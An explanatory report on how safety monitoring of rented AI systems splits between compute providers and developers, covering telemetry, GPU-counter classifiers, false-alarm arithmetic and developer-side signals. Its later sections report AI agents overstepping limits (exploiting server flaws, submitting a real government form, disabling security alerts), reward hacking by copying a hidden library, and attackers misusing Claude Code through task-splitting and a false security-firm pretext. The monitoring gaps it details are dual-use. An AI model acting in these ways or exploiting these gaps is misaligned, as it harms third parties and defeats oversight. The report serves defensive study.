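# Dividing Safety Monitoring Between Compute Providers and AI Developers

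## The layers of a rented AI system and who runs each

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models often train and run them on machines that another company operates. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes this largely to cost, since the most advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and renting spares the developer the expense of building one. When a developer rents, the company that runs the machines can track electricity use, network traffic and account activity, while the developer can read what people asked the model and what the model wrote and did. Anyone who wants to monitor such a system for danger therefore has to divide the work between the two companies, which requires knowing which company runs each part.

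A compute provider is a company that runs the data centre, servers and network on which an AI workload runs. A workload is any job on those machines, such as training a model, evaluating a finished one or answering users' requests. A developer is a company that trains a model or runs it as its own product or experiment. A tenant is anyone who rents machines from a compute provider. The tenant is often the developer, but it can also be a bank that rents servers for its payroll.

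### From the building to the agent

A developer that wants to train a new model on rented machines depends first on land, a building, electricity and cooling. Several firms can be involved in this layer alone, as at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. According to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026), the data centre developer Crusoe is building the campus for OpenAI and Oracle. The campus draws power mainly from the regional grid, with a 350-megawatt gas plant as backup. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data centre directory, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, and notes that Oracle does not operate the facility. By September 2026 Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of computing equipment. "Compute provider" can therefore refer to several firms at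 one site, and the firm that notices an odd power draw may have no contract with the developer.

The next layer consists of the servers and their graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic of training. The provider installs, checks and replaces them. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs for AI work, takes a faulty server out of use automatically and replaces the broken part. It asks customers only to make sure their jobs can survive losing a server, mainly by regularly saving checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model.

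These servers use two networks. Inside the data centre, a very fast fabric lets thousands of GPUs exchange intermediate results during training. CoreWeave operates the fabric and its switches, and gives customers the layout so that they can place jobs well. A second network connects the servers to the outside world, and engineers call the outgoing traffic egress. The provider and the customer share control of that connection. Under Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model*, which covers the cloud service that Crusoe sells under its own name, the company writes the firewall rules that a cluster needs to function, while the customer writes the rules that expose its own applications.

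Providers differ in what they run above the hardware. Many install a hypervisor, software that divides a physical server into virtual machines and keeps them apart. This gives the provider a layer of its own software beneath the tenant's. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the hypervisor and everything beneath it, according to its *Shared Responsibility Model*. Other providers rent out bare metal, a whole physical server without the provider's hypervisor. CoreWeave's managed clusters, for example, run directly on the servers, and customers get no virtual machines.

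Responsibility for the operating system varies too. On AWS's basic rented machine, the customer manages the operating system, including security patches. CoreWeave and Crusoe supply the operating system image and let the customer decide when to install a new version, although CoreWeave will move customers off a version that has reached end of life. A monitoring tool inside the operating system would therefore need only the customer's cooperation on some clouds, but both the customer's and the provider's on others.

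A job scheduler then assigns jobs to servers. CoreWeave and Crusoe both use Kubernetes, open-source software for running jobs across many machines, and both operate its control plane. A control plane is the interface for creating and changing machines, networks and permissions, and is separate from the work done on them. The developer writes the training job and submits it with the software that coordinates training across servers, and the provider's systems start it. The developer may also add its own scheduler.

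That run produces the model, a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts step by step. The developer writes the training code, picks the data and decides when to stop. The weights are usually stored on the provider's disks, but CoreWeave leaves customers to organise and protect what they store, and opens customer data only when critical operations require it.

The top layer is present when the developer runs the model as an agent, meaning that the model works through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps. Agents can also run during training, because developers teach models to use tools by having them practise. Developers often confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what it can reach. They may also keep a transcript of each run, with the model's inputs, tool calls, outputs and chain of thought, which is the reasoning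 it writes out before it answers or acts.

CoreWeave's and Crusoe's lists of who manages what both end with the customer's workloads and data, and neither has a separate entry for models or agents. A payroll program and an agent with a web browser therefore fall under the same heading, and the provider disclaims responsibility for both.

### Companies that are both provider and developer

Some companies run every layer. Epoch AI lists Meta as both owner and user of its Prometheus data centre. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta serves both OpenAI and Microsoft. Google trains its own models and rents computing power to others, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much goes to each use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts the share of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip.

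A developer can also rent compute from a competitor. SpaceXAI, which develops frontier models, owns the Colossus 1 data centre, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a rival developer, as the data centre's user. Such a tenant has a commercial reason to hide its work from the compute provider, for instance through confidential computing, which uses hardware protection to keep the tenant's memory unreadable to the provider.

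Heim and colleagues count a company's in-house data centres as compute provision too. Otherwise, a developer could avoid any oversight scheme by classifying its own use as internal.

### Shared responsibility and its assumption about the tenant

The cloud industry already divides security work under a rule called shared responsibility, in which the provider secures the platform and the tenant secures what it runs there. AWS calls the provider's part security "of" the cloud and the tenant's part security "in" the cloud. Organisations that ran their own machines had little need for this division because, as Microsoft observed in an early account of the rule, one owner put most or all of the security in place.

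Where the line falls depends on what the customer buys. Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, set out three service models for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology:

- Infrastructure as a service: the customer rents processing, storage and networks, and controls the operating system, the storage and the applications.
- Platform as a service: the customer runs its own applications with languages and tools that the provider supports. It controls those applications but has no say over the operating system or servers.
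- Software as a service: the customer uses the provider's application, through a browser for example, and controls at most a few settings.

The training job described above is closest to infrastructure as a service, even when the provider supplies the operating system image. Heim and colleagues class access to ready-made AI models as software as a service. A managed model service, in which the compute provider hosts a developer's model and sells access to it, roughly fits that category.

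Microsoft holds customers responsible for their data, endpoints, accounts and access management whatever service they buy, and it has since written a version of this rule for AI services. Other duties fall to both the provider and the customer. For example, AWS patches its infrastructure, and the customer patches its own operating system. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, acknowledges that the boundary "isn't always clear-cut".

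The scheme rests on the assumption that the tenant is accountable and knows what its own software does. Contracts establish the accountability. AWS's customer agreement, last revised in June 2026, makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, authorised or not, except where AWS's own breach caused it. AWS agrees not to access or use customer content except as needed to run the service or obey the law. It may suspend a customer immediately, on notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to the service or to a third party.

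A contract clause can make a tenant responsible for its software without giving the tenant knowledge of what the software will do. This hardly matters with ordinary software, since the tenant wrote or chose the program and can usually say what it is for. A developer still training a new model knows its own code but does not yet know everything the model will be able to do. When the developer gives an agent a task, it does not pick the individual steps. AWS's wording is broad enough to make the developer answerable for those steps anyway, including ones it would never have approved and has not noticed.

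### What safety monitoring looks for

Safety monitoring of rented AI systems is meant to detect four main dangers, and Heim and colleagues include versions of all four among the uses they propose for compute providers.

One danger is an undeclared large training run, in which a tenant trains a model big enough to fall under a reporting rule or its own public commitments without disclosing it. Heim and colleagues had in mind the reporting duties of a US executive order that the government has since revoked, but a hidden run can matter wherever another rule or promise applies. A second danger is misuse by customers, who may use a model for harm through the developer's service or run a harmful system of their own on rented machines. A third is theft of model weights, because a thief can run the model elsewhere without the developer's safeguards. Finally, an agent may act outside its task, for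 example by accessing systems it was not meant to reach. The extreme case in Heim and colleagues' paper is an AI system that behaves like a computer worm.

The suspect differs from one danger to the next, and so does whose reports can be relied on. A developer has good reason to report stolen weights but little reason to report its own undeclared run. A customer who misuses a model will try to look like any other customer. When an agent goes astray, the developer may be honest but unaware of it.

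Compute providers already monitor their machines closely, but mostly for faults and performance. In the winter before March 2026, cold weather disrupted liquid cooling at Abilene and took several buildings offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. A fault like that is obvious, and both provider and tenant want it fixed. The four dangers, however, can arise while every GPU works normally, and in most of them someone is trying to avoid detection.

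Fault monitoring still produces data that a safety team could use. Crusoe automatically collects measurements, called telemetry, from its GPUs, their interconnect and the host servers. But it leaves application monitoring to the customer and collects logs from individual servers only where the customer has installed Crusoe's log collector.

Mistakes also do more harm in safety monitoring than in hardware monitoring. A hardware check that wrongly flags a server leaves it idle for a while, but a false safety alarm could halt a long training run or put an innocent customer under suspicion. In security operations, the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags. Escalation means passing an alert to someone with the knowledge or authority to act on it, within a set time.

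### How little each side knows about the other

*Workload Intelligence* (Huang, Parayil and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Microsoft and two American universities, describes cloud workloads as "essentially opaque to the cloud platform". The platform typically receives only the type of virtual machine the tenant wants and perhaps a label, such as one that lets the provider reclaim the machine when it needs the capacity. Workloads receive about as little information from the platform. They may get measurements from their own virtual machines and an occasional warning, such as when the provider is about to reclaim a machine.

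The researchers studied a large provider's internal workloads, including web search and office software. They asked how much downtime or delay 990 of these workloads could tolerate and received answers for 188, which together used 1.4 million processor cores. The company ran these workloads on its own cloud, yet its platform lacked basic information about them. A company that is both provider and developer should therefore not assume that the two sides already share information.

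*Cloud abstractions for AI workloads* (Canini, Benson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap for AI jobs. Tenants cannot see the network layout or how busy the cluster is, partly because providers withhold these details for competitive reasons or to stay free to change their infrastructure. Providers do not know how a training job's parts communicate or how its settings change during the run.

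Both papers propose a way for the two sides to share more information, and Huang and colleagues estimate that theirs would cut customers' prices by 48.8% on average. But the proposals are designed for efficiency and would only partly help with safety. A tenant will willingly describe its workload to get a discount, but one that wants to hide a training run will omit it or lie.

Heim and colleagues argue that billing records and basic hardware data, which providers already hold, would probably let them develop ways to tell training from inference (running a finished model) and to estimate how much computing a job used. But a provider cannot currently verify which data went into the model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

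Suppose a large volume of data leaves the training cluster. The provider can measure the transfer but cannot tell whether it is a routine backup of the weights or a theft. The developer knows which backups it scheduled but may not be monitoring that connection. Whoever divides the monitoring has to decide which of them should watch for such transfers and what the other must tell it so that it can interpret an alert.

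## What the compute provider can see

A compute provider collects data about its tenants to bill them, repair machines and isolate tenants from one another. Almost every provider has customer and billing records, power readings, network records and control plane logs. Some can also read the memory of a tenant's virtual machine or the performance counters on its GPUs, but this requires special tools and depends on how the tenant rents the machine.

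### Customer and billing records

When a customer opens an account, the provider records their name, payment details, contact people and the network addresses they log in from. Its billing system also records what they rent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists hardware configuration, chip type, chip-hours used and network layout among the data that providers already hold for commercial reasons. Customers can't easily falsify their chip-hours, since the provider's own systems count them. Giving a false name is easier, and customer identification rules try to address this.

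A compute provider can use chip-hours to calculate the most training a tenant could have done. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a tenant that rents 10,000 of them for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Real jobs reach only part of the peak. At 40%, the total would be about 10²⁵, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A tenant with 100 H100s could perform at most about a fortieth of that threshold in a month.

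Ansari describes a proposal in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold. A provider can calculate this total for every customer without opening any files.

The bill doesn't show how the tenant used the computing it rented. One large training run, fifty small ones and a chatbot with millions of users could all produce the same bill. Each provider also sees only its own share of a developer's computing, so a developer that rents from three providers looks smaller to each of them than it is.

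### Power draw

Providers meter electricity for the whole building and often for individual racks or servers. A large training run tends to hold a high, steady load for days or weeks, because thousands of GPUs work together on the same job. The load from a service that answers users is more likely to rise and fall with demand.

What a provider can detect from power use depends on where it measures. Ansari cites about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, which is an average of 150 kilowatts. At a site like Abilene, with 618 megawatts of computing equipment, that would be roughly one part in 4,000 of the load. The provider could not pick out such a run from a meter at the substation, but it could easily see a frontier run that fills whole buildings.

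Climate simulations, molecular modelling and financial calculations can also keep machines busy for long periods, and Ansari concludes that power readings alone cannot distinguish them from AI training. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no published false positive rate for detecting training from power, so a provider that relied on power alone would not know how often it mistook other work for AI training.

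### Network flow records

A flow record summarises an exchange between two machines. It gives the addresses and ports at both ends, the protocol, the number of bytes and packets, and the start and end times, but none of the content. Providers use these records to find congestion and attacks.

Network traffic records show the volume, timing and destination of traffic. A provider can notice that a training cluster has sent ten terabytes to an address it had never contacted before, or that one server is trying to connect to thousands of addresses in a minute. It can also match destinations against lists of known criminal servers. Unusual or suspicious traffic can be the first sign of trouble, as when Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alerts about servers on which developers were training an agent.

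A provider usually cannot tell from a flow record whether the traffic was legitimate. Most traffic is encrypted, and an address may belong to a large storage or code-hosting service that thousands of companies use for ordinary work. The record also identifies the server but not the program, so if a developer's backup program and an AI agent run on the same server, the record doesn't show which of them opened the connection.

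### Control-plane logs

Control-plane logs cover requests such as copying a disk or opening a firewall port. They typically record the account or credential behind each request, the time, the network address it came from and whether it succeeded.

This makes the log useful against theft of model weights. A thief who has broken into a developer's cloud account might create a new credential, give it access to the storage that holds the weights, copy the data to a new disk and attach that disk to another machine. Each step would leave an entry in the log, and the sequence might look suspicious even if each entry looked routine on its own.

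The log identifies a credential, which someone other than its owner may be using. A thief with an engineer's password appears in the log as the engineer, and so does an agent using an access key the engineer gave it. The control plane also doesn't normally record what happens inside a machine once it is running. If the developer logs in and starts a program, or assigns jobs through its own scheduler, the provider's log may show only that the machine exists.

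### Reading a virtual machine's memory from outside

To see which programs are running, the provider has to look inside the virtual machine. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, Sanoj and Nath, 2026) describes virtual machine introspection, which monitors a virtual machine's memory and processes from the hypervisor without installing software inside it. An intruder who takes over the virtual machine can switch off a security program running there, but will find it much harder to interfere with one running in the hypervisor.

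Google Cloud sells a service of this kind, Virtual Machine Threat Detection. The hypervisor reads the memory of a running machine without pausing it, just after the machine starts and then every 30 minutes. To find cryptocurrency miners, the service examines the names of running applications, the processor time each uses, hashes of memory pages (short fingerprints of their contents), the processor's performance counters and information about the machine code. It then checks whether these match known mining software.

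The service also looks for rootkits, malicious programs that hide in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It identifies the operating system, finds the kernel's code in memory and compares its hash with that of a clean copy. At least once a day, the service also makes a temporary copy of the machine's disk and scans the files for known malware.

Scanning memory for malware signatures works well for software already known to be malicious. It is much less useful for detecting an AI agent misusing ordinary tools, since a command line, a web client and a Python program match no malware signature. It may also miss a program that starts and finishes between two scans.

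The service cannot scan Google Cloud's Confidential VMs, whose memory is encrypted, or disks encrypted with keys that the customer supplies or manages. Its coverage of Windows is limited. It also does not support machines with Arm-based processors, which matters for AI because some of NVIDIA's recent servers pair its GPUs with its own Arm-based processors.

Google designed the service to protect its customers. The findings appear in the customer's security console, and the customer can switch the scans off. A provider could use the same technique to detect misconduct by customers, but it would need different terms and would have to scan for different things.

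NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes Argus, software that runs on a BlueField data processing unit, a network card with its own processor and memory. The card reads selected parts of the server's main memory directly. Argus first identifies the version of the Linux kernel, then uses a map of that version to find the kernel's lists of processes, open files and connections, and turns the raw bytes into readable records. Because Argus runs on the card, it does not depend on the hypervisor and also works on bare metal, where the provider has no hypervisor.

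Argus's output is much more detailed than a flow record. For each process, Argus can report the command line, a hash of the program file, the files opened, and the TCP connections made, with byte counts. It can also list commands typed into Bash, a common Linux command line, and raise an alert when someone clears the Bash history, when a process has hidden itself, or when a connection carries more data than a set limit. With these records, a provider could tell the backup program from the agent if they run as separate processes.

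Argus can also compare a container, a packaged application with everything it needs to run, with the package it started from. NVIDIA reasons that containers started from the same package should behave alike, so an unfamiliar program or library suggests a break-in. This reasoning is sound for a service that does the same thing all day, but it suits agents less well because a coding agent's job may include installing software and running programs it has just written. An alert for any program missing from the original package could fire constantly during normal work, and an operator who turned it off would lose the warning of a real intrusion.

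Argus also supports only Linux systems and requires a BlueField-3 card or later, and NVIDIA has tested it with only the KVM family of hypervisors. The company is building BlueField-4 processors into every compute and storage system of its Vera Rubin platform, so the necessary hardware should become more common. NVIDIA claims that its security software detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than software-only tools that run without an agent on the server. It describes no test supporting this figure, and detection speed does not measure how many alerts are correct.

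Tenants may object to this much detail. In an earlier version of the guide, NVIDIA argued that Argus does not violate privacy because it extracts information only from kernel structures. The current version lists command lines and Bash commands among the output, and those can contain file names, project names or even passwords. A provider that turns Argus on should therefore tell its tenants who receives the records and how long it keeps them.

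### Why the GPU largely escapes inspection

Tools that read a server's main memory can find the program that started a training job. They reveal little about the job itself because, as Edera's *GPU Runtime Security* explains, most of the work happens on the GPU. Edera sells security software for this problem. Its account covers tools that watch the server's kernel, but much of the reasoning also applies to a hypervisor.

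An ordinary program must send a request to the kernel to open a file or send data, and a security tool can monitor those requests. To run a GPU program, by contrast, software on the server packages the program and its data and passes them to the GPU's driver. The kernel receives one general request to run a job, with no description of what the job does. The GPU then executes billions of instructions under the control of its own firmware and makes no further requests that a kernel tool could observe.

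The GPU also has its own memory, separate from the server's main memory. During training it holds the weights, the data the model is currently processing and the intermediate results. The GPU copies data to and from main memory by direct memory access, which bypasses the central processor. Someone inspecting main memory may see data on its way to the GPU but will not find the working copy of the model.

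Training on many GPUs creates traffic between them. Within a server, GPUs can exchange results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips, or directly across the server's internal bus. According to Edera, this traffic never passes through the central processor or main memory, so software that monitors only those components doesn't detect it. Traffic between servers passes through switches that the provider usually operates. The provider can count the bytes there, but the count would not show whether the model was harmless or dangerous.

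Cloud companies often strengthen the separation by assigning a whole GPU to one virtual machine, which is called pass-through. NVIDIA's *Using GPU Pass-Through* states that only the driver inside that virtual machine then uses the GPU, and that tools working through the hypervisor cannot monitor the GPU's performance. NVIDIA also requires that GPUs directly connected by NVLink all go to the same virtual machine, so their traffic stays inside a single tenant's environment.

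Someone with full control of the physical server may still be able to read parts of a passed-through GPU's memory with low-level tools. They would find mostly numbers, and to interpret them they would need to know how the tenant's software had arranged them. Confidential computing also prevents the provider from reading the virtual machine's main memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that it isolates the machine cryptographically from the hypervisor and the provider's administrators.

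### Which methods are ready for use

Ansari reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and rated how close each is to practical use. "Deployable now" means that a working prototype or a production system exists. "Near-term" means that engineers still have work to do but need no fundamental research. The ratings relevant to a compute provider are these:

| Method | Rating in April 2026 | Main weakness |
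|---|---|---|
| Billing and configuration records | Deployable now | Each provider sees only its own customers |
| Sorting workloads into training and other uses | Deployable now if tenants cooperate; near-term if they try to hide | Little testing against tenants who hide their work |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing looks similar |
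| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Providers would have to coordinate |
| Checking a chip's location by signal delay | Near-term in software | Well-equipped operators might fake the location |
| Counting operations on the chip itself | Needs research | No working prototype |

Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work and did not test the methods. "Deployable now" is also a low standard for a safety system, since a method can run in production and still produce more false alarms than anyone can investigate. The review doesn't rate hypervisor inspection, although Google already sells it.

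Counting operations on the chip would give a provider or regulator a direct measure of training. The H100 already has performance counters that could serve as a starting point, but they were not designed to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a full system, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. For now, providers have to work with ordinary readings.

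Ansari could cite workload classifiers that had reached 95% accuracy on data from an MIT computing cluster, but no systematic test against tenants trying to hide their workloads. Researchers published such a test two months later.

### An experiment with GPU counters

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) asked whether simple readings from a GPU are enough to tell if it is training a model. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and the University of Virginia. They presented the paper at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

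They used nine GPU counters available through NVIDIA's management software: how busy the processor is, how busy the memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the rest of the server. They read each counter once a second, which does not measurably slow the job. More detailed profiling tools exist, but Rahman and Tajdari report that one such approach adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, far too much for constant use.

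The researchers then ran 1,404 jobs on nine GPU models, six made for data centres and three for consumer machines. Of these jobs, 867 were training runs, ranging from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters. Another 352 were inference runs, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle GPUs. The jobs took about 117 GPU-hours in total and produced 445,310 sets of readings.

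One reason to expect training to look different from inference is that it requires an extra step. Inference requires only a forward pass, in which the model computes an answer. Training also requires a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much computation as running inference on it.

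A snapshot of a workload is not enough to tell whether it is training. In a separate test of 286 non-training configurations on one GPU model, 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training. The researchers therefore looked at how the readings changed over time. They cut each run into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each window, such as average power, how much power varied and whether memory use rose in a regular pattern. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified each window as training or non-training.

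To test the classifier, they divided the runs into five groups, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. All windows from one run stayed in the same group, so the classifier was never tested on a run it had been trained on. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the windows of training activity (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other windows as training. Accuracy was still 98.15% with five-second windows, so the classifier needed little time to decide.

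The researchers also left out one GPU model at a time, trained the classifier on the other eight and tested it on the missing one. Accuracy on ordinary workloads stayed above 99% for every GPU model. A provider might therefore be able to use such a classifier on new NVIDIA hardware without first collecting thousands of examples. Accuracy falls for some deliberately disguised workloads. The classifier detected 43% to 87% of the hardest ones when its training data did not include that kind.

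The jobs differ from those in a large cloud in ways that could matter. No job used more than one server or more than eight GPUs, while frontier training uses thousands. The researchers did not test services that handle many users at once, or chips from companies other than NVIDIA. Their list of ordinary training categories does not include reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Developers use it to train agents. Because it alternates between inference and updating weights, it may look less like the training in the experiment.

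A provider also needs readings it can trust. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant does not control the host operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. But on bare metal the tenant may control the operating system, and with pass-through the GPU's driver runs inside the tenant's virtual machine. In either case, the tenant could withhold or alter the readings. A provider could instead use Argus, which reports GPU measurements every second by default. NVIDIA does not define the individual measurements in its guide, so the provider would have to check whether they include the nine that the classifier needs.

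### How many flags would be right

Whether an accuracy of 98.2% is high enough to act on depends on what share of all the jobs the provider checks are the kind it is looking for.

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs a day, of which 100 are training runs that it should flag and the other 9,900 are not training. If the error rates from the experiment apply to whole jobs, the detector would catch 98.9% of the training runs, or about 99. It would also flag 3.06% of the other jobs, or about 303. Only about a quarter of the 402 flags would be correct.

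In the experiment, about 97% of flags were right. The result differs here because training made up 62% of the experiment's runs but makes up only 1% of the jobs in the example. Even a small error rate produces many false alarms across 9,900 harmless jobs.

If an analyst needed an hour to check each flag, 402 flags would fill the working day of about 50 people, and about 38 of them would spend it checking flags on innocent customers.

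The classifier gives each window a probability of being training, so the provider can demand a higher probability before it raises a flag. Rahman and Tajdari expect a compute provider to choose such a stricter threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers, while a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms in order to miss less. They publish no error rates for other thresholds. As an illustration, assume that a stricter one caught 90% of training runs and wrongly flagged 0.5% of other jobs:

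| Approach | Training runs caught | Training runs missed | Other jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates from the experiment | 99 | 1 | 303 | 25% |
| Stricter threshold (invented rates) | 90 | 10 | 50 | 64% |
| Error rates from the experiment, after removing 9,500 small jobs | 99 | 1 | 12 | 89% |

The stricter threshold would spare about 250 customers a false flag each day, but the provider would miss nine more training runs. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the provider is looking for. Missing nine small runs may not matter much, but one of the nine could be a large undeclared run, which is what the system is meant to find.

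A better option, shown in the last row, is for the provider to first use the billing records it already has to rule out jobs that are too small to matter. If this removed 9,500 jobs without losing any of the 100 it is looking for, only 400 harmless jobs would remain, and the same classifier would wrongly flag about 12 of them. This assumes that the classifier does as well on large jobs as it did on the small ones in the experiment.

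Removing small jobs would also filter out small training runs, which the example does not account for. Many cloud customers train small models for ordinary reasons. If 1,000 of the 9,900 other jobs were small training runs, the detector would correctly flag about 989 of them as training. The analysts would then have nearly 1,400 flags to check, and only about 7% would concern a run the provider cared about.

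Rahman and Tajdari measured errors per 30-second window, so their error rates may not hold for whole jobs. If the provider flagged an hour-long job whenever any one of its 120 windows looked like training, and errors occurred independently, it would wrongly flag almost 98% of harmless jobs. If it flagged a job only when most windows looked like training, independent errors would almost never cause a false flag. The real rate probably falls between these two, because a harmless job that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next. A provider would have to measure the rate for whole jobs on its own machines before relying on any of these numbers.

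Even with lower error rates, the counters would show the provider only what kind of computation a GPU is doing. Rahman and Tajdari present it as an advantage that the counters reveal nothing about the model's weights, its training data or the content it processes, but this also means they can't show whether the model is behaving well. An agent that fixes a bug and an agent that breaks into another company's server can both appear as ordinary inference, with similar power draw and memory use. If an agent broke into a server during a declared training run, the classifier could correctly label the job as training, and the provider would have no reason to look further.

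## What only the developer can see

Telling whether an agent is fixing a bug or breaking into another company's server requires knowing what task it was given and what it did to complete it. The developer has both pieces of information. It also has data from inside the model and from its customers' accounts, which a compute provider does not normally receive.

| Developer's signal | Question it can answer | Nearest signal the provider has |
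|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What did someone ask for, and what did the model give them? | Size and timing of encrypted traffic |
| Tool calls | Which actions did the agent take for this task? | Connections and, on some machines, command lines |
| Chain of thought | What reason did the model write down for an action? | None |
| Rewards and test scores | Is the model learning to cheat? | Length of the run and GPU activity |
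| Activations | Does the model's internal state resemble known misbehaviour? | Amount of GPU memory in use |
| Patterns across user accounts | Do separate requests belong to one campaign? | One account, the developer's, for all its users |

### Whether an action was part of the task

The prompt states the task, and the tool calls record what the agent did. Comparing the two is the most direct way to find an agent that has gone outside its task.

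Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude, the company's model. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool.

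In one test, Claude had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy did not load, Claude submitted the real form on the government website instead, according to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. A flow record would show a connection to that website, but it would look the same if the task had been to file the real form. Only the prompt shows that Claude should have stayed on the practice copy.

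In another case, a university's scientific computing service kept returning an error. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, searched the site, found a flaw that let it run commands on the server, and used the flaw to run its calculation. A list of approved destinations would probably not have prevented the break-in, since Claude had been trying to use that service. The break-in is visible in the individual tool calls.

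Some providers could obtain part of this record. NVIDIA's Argus, for example, can list the commands typed on a server. But an agent that a security company uses to test a client's defences runs many of the same commands as an intruder, and the provider doesn't know which commands the client has authorised.

The limits of a task can be unclear even to someone who has the prompt. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as also applying to monitoring notifications. A reviewer who sees both the instruction and the action can see how the agent misread its task. A provider might notice that the alerts had stopped, but would not know why.

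### The model's reasons and internal state

Chain of thought can show why an agent took a step. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, several Claude models reached real systems on the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one of them, Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary in its environment. Anthropic classed this as biased reasoning, a tendency to disregard or misinterpret evidence. A developer would respond differently if a model wrote that it knew the target was real and then attacked it anyway.

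In a statement quoted by iXBT, Anthropic cautions that a model's explanation of its own actions does not reliably establish its motives.

Activations give the developer a signal that does not depend on what the model writes. They are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes text. A developer can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them. The simplest kind multiplies each activation *a* by a learned weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

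score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b))

The developer sets the probe's weights using transcripts that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. A score near 1 means the activations resemble those from the harmful transcripts, so the probe may miss kinds of misbehaviour that the transcripts do not include. A provider that somehow copied the activations from the GPU's memory would not have the labelled transcripts.

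### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning gives a model a reward, a number that reflects how well it did on a task, and makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. Developers plot the average reward as training proceeds. A rising curve usually means the model is getting better at its tasks, but it can also mean the model is learning to cheat.

For example, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It could send test inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw in this set-up that let it write files into the environment where the library was stored, and it used the flaw to access the original program. It then copied the program exactly and received a positive reward, so training reinforced the cheating.

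That copy would count as a success on a reward curve. OpenAI found such cases by reviewing the chains of thought, and concluded that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the models that in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The GPUs would have been doing the same kind of work throughout those runs.

Test scores can also give a developer reason to look more closely. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, and 198 of its 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any model in OpenAI's internal evaluations. If a new model suddenly answered many of those tasks correctly, OpenAI would need to read the transcripts before crediting it with a new skill.

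OpenAI now also tracks how often its monitors flag misbehaviour at each stage of reinforcement learning. It uses the results to investigate what the model is learning and to decide whether to continue, change or pause the run.

### Patterns across accounts

A developer that sells access to its model may have millions of users, while the compute provider has one customer, the developer. The developer can tell which account sent which request and whether several accounts are working toward the same goal.

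Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, shows why the developer's view matters. A group that Anthropic judged with high confidence to be Chinese state-sponsored used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack.

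The attackers divided the work into small requests that looked harmless on their own. They also told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity company and was testing defences. A request to check a network for weaknesses fits that story, but the story is less plausible once an investigator can see requests to find flaws, collect passwords and sort stolen data from one organisation after another. At the peak, Claude also made thousands of requests, often several per second, far more than a person could type.

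Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days determining the extent of the campaign, closing accounts as it identified them. The attackers' requests would probably have looked like any other inference to the company that ran the servers.

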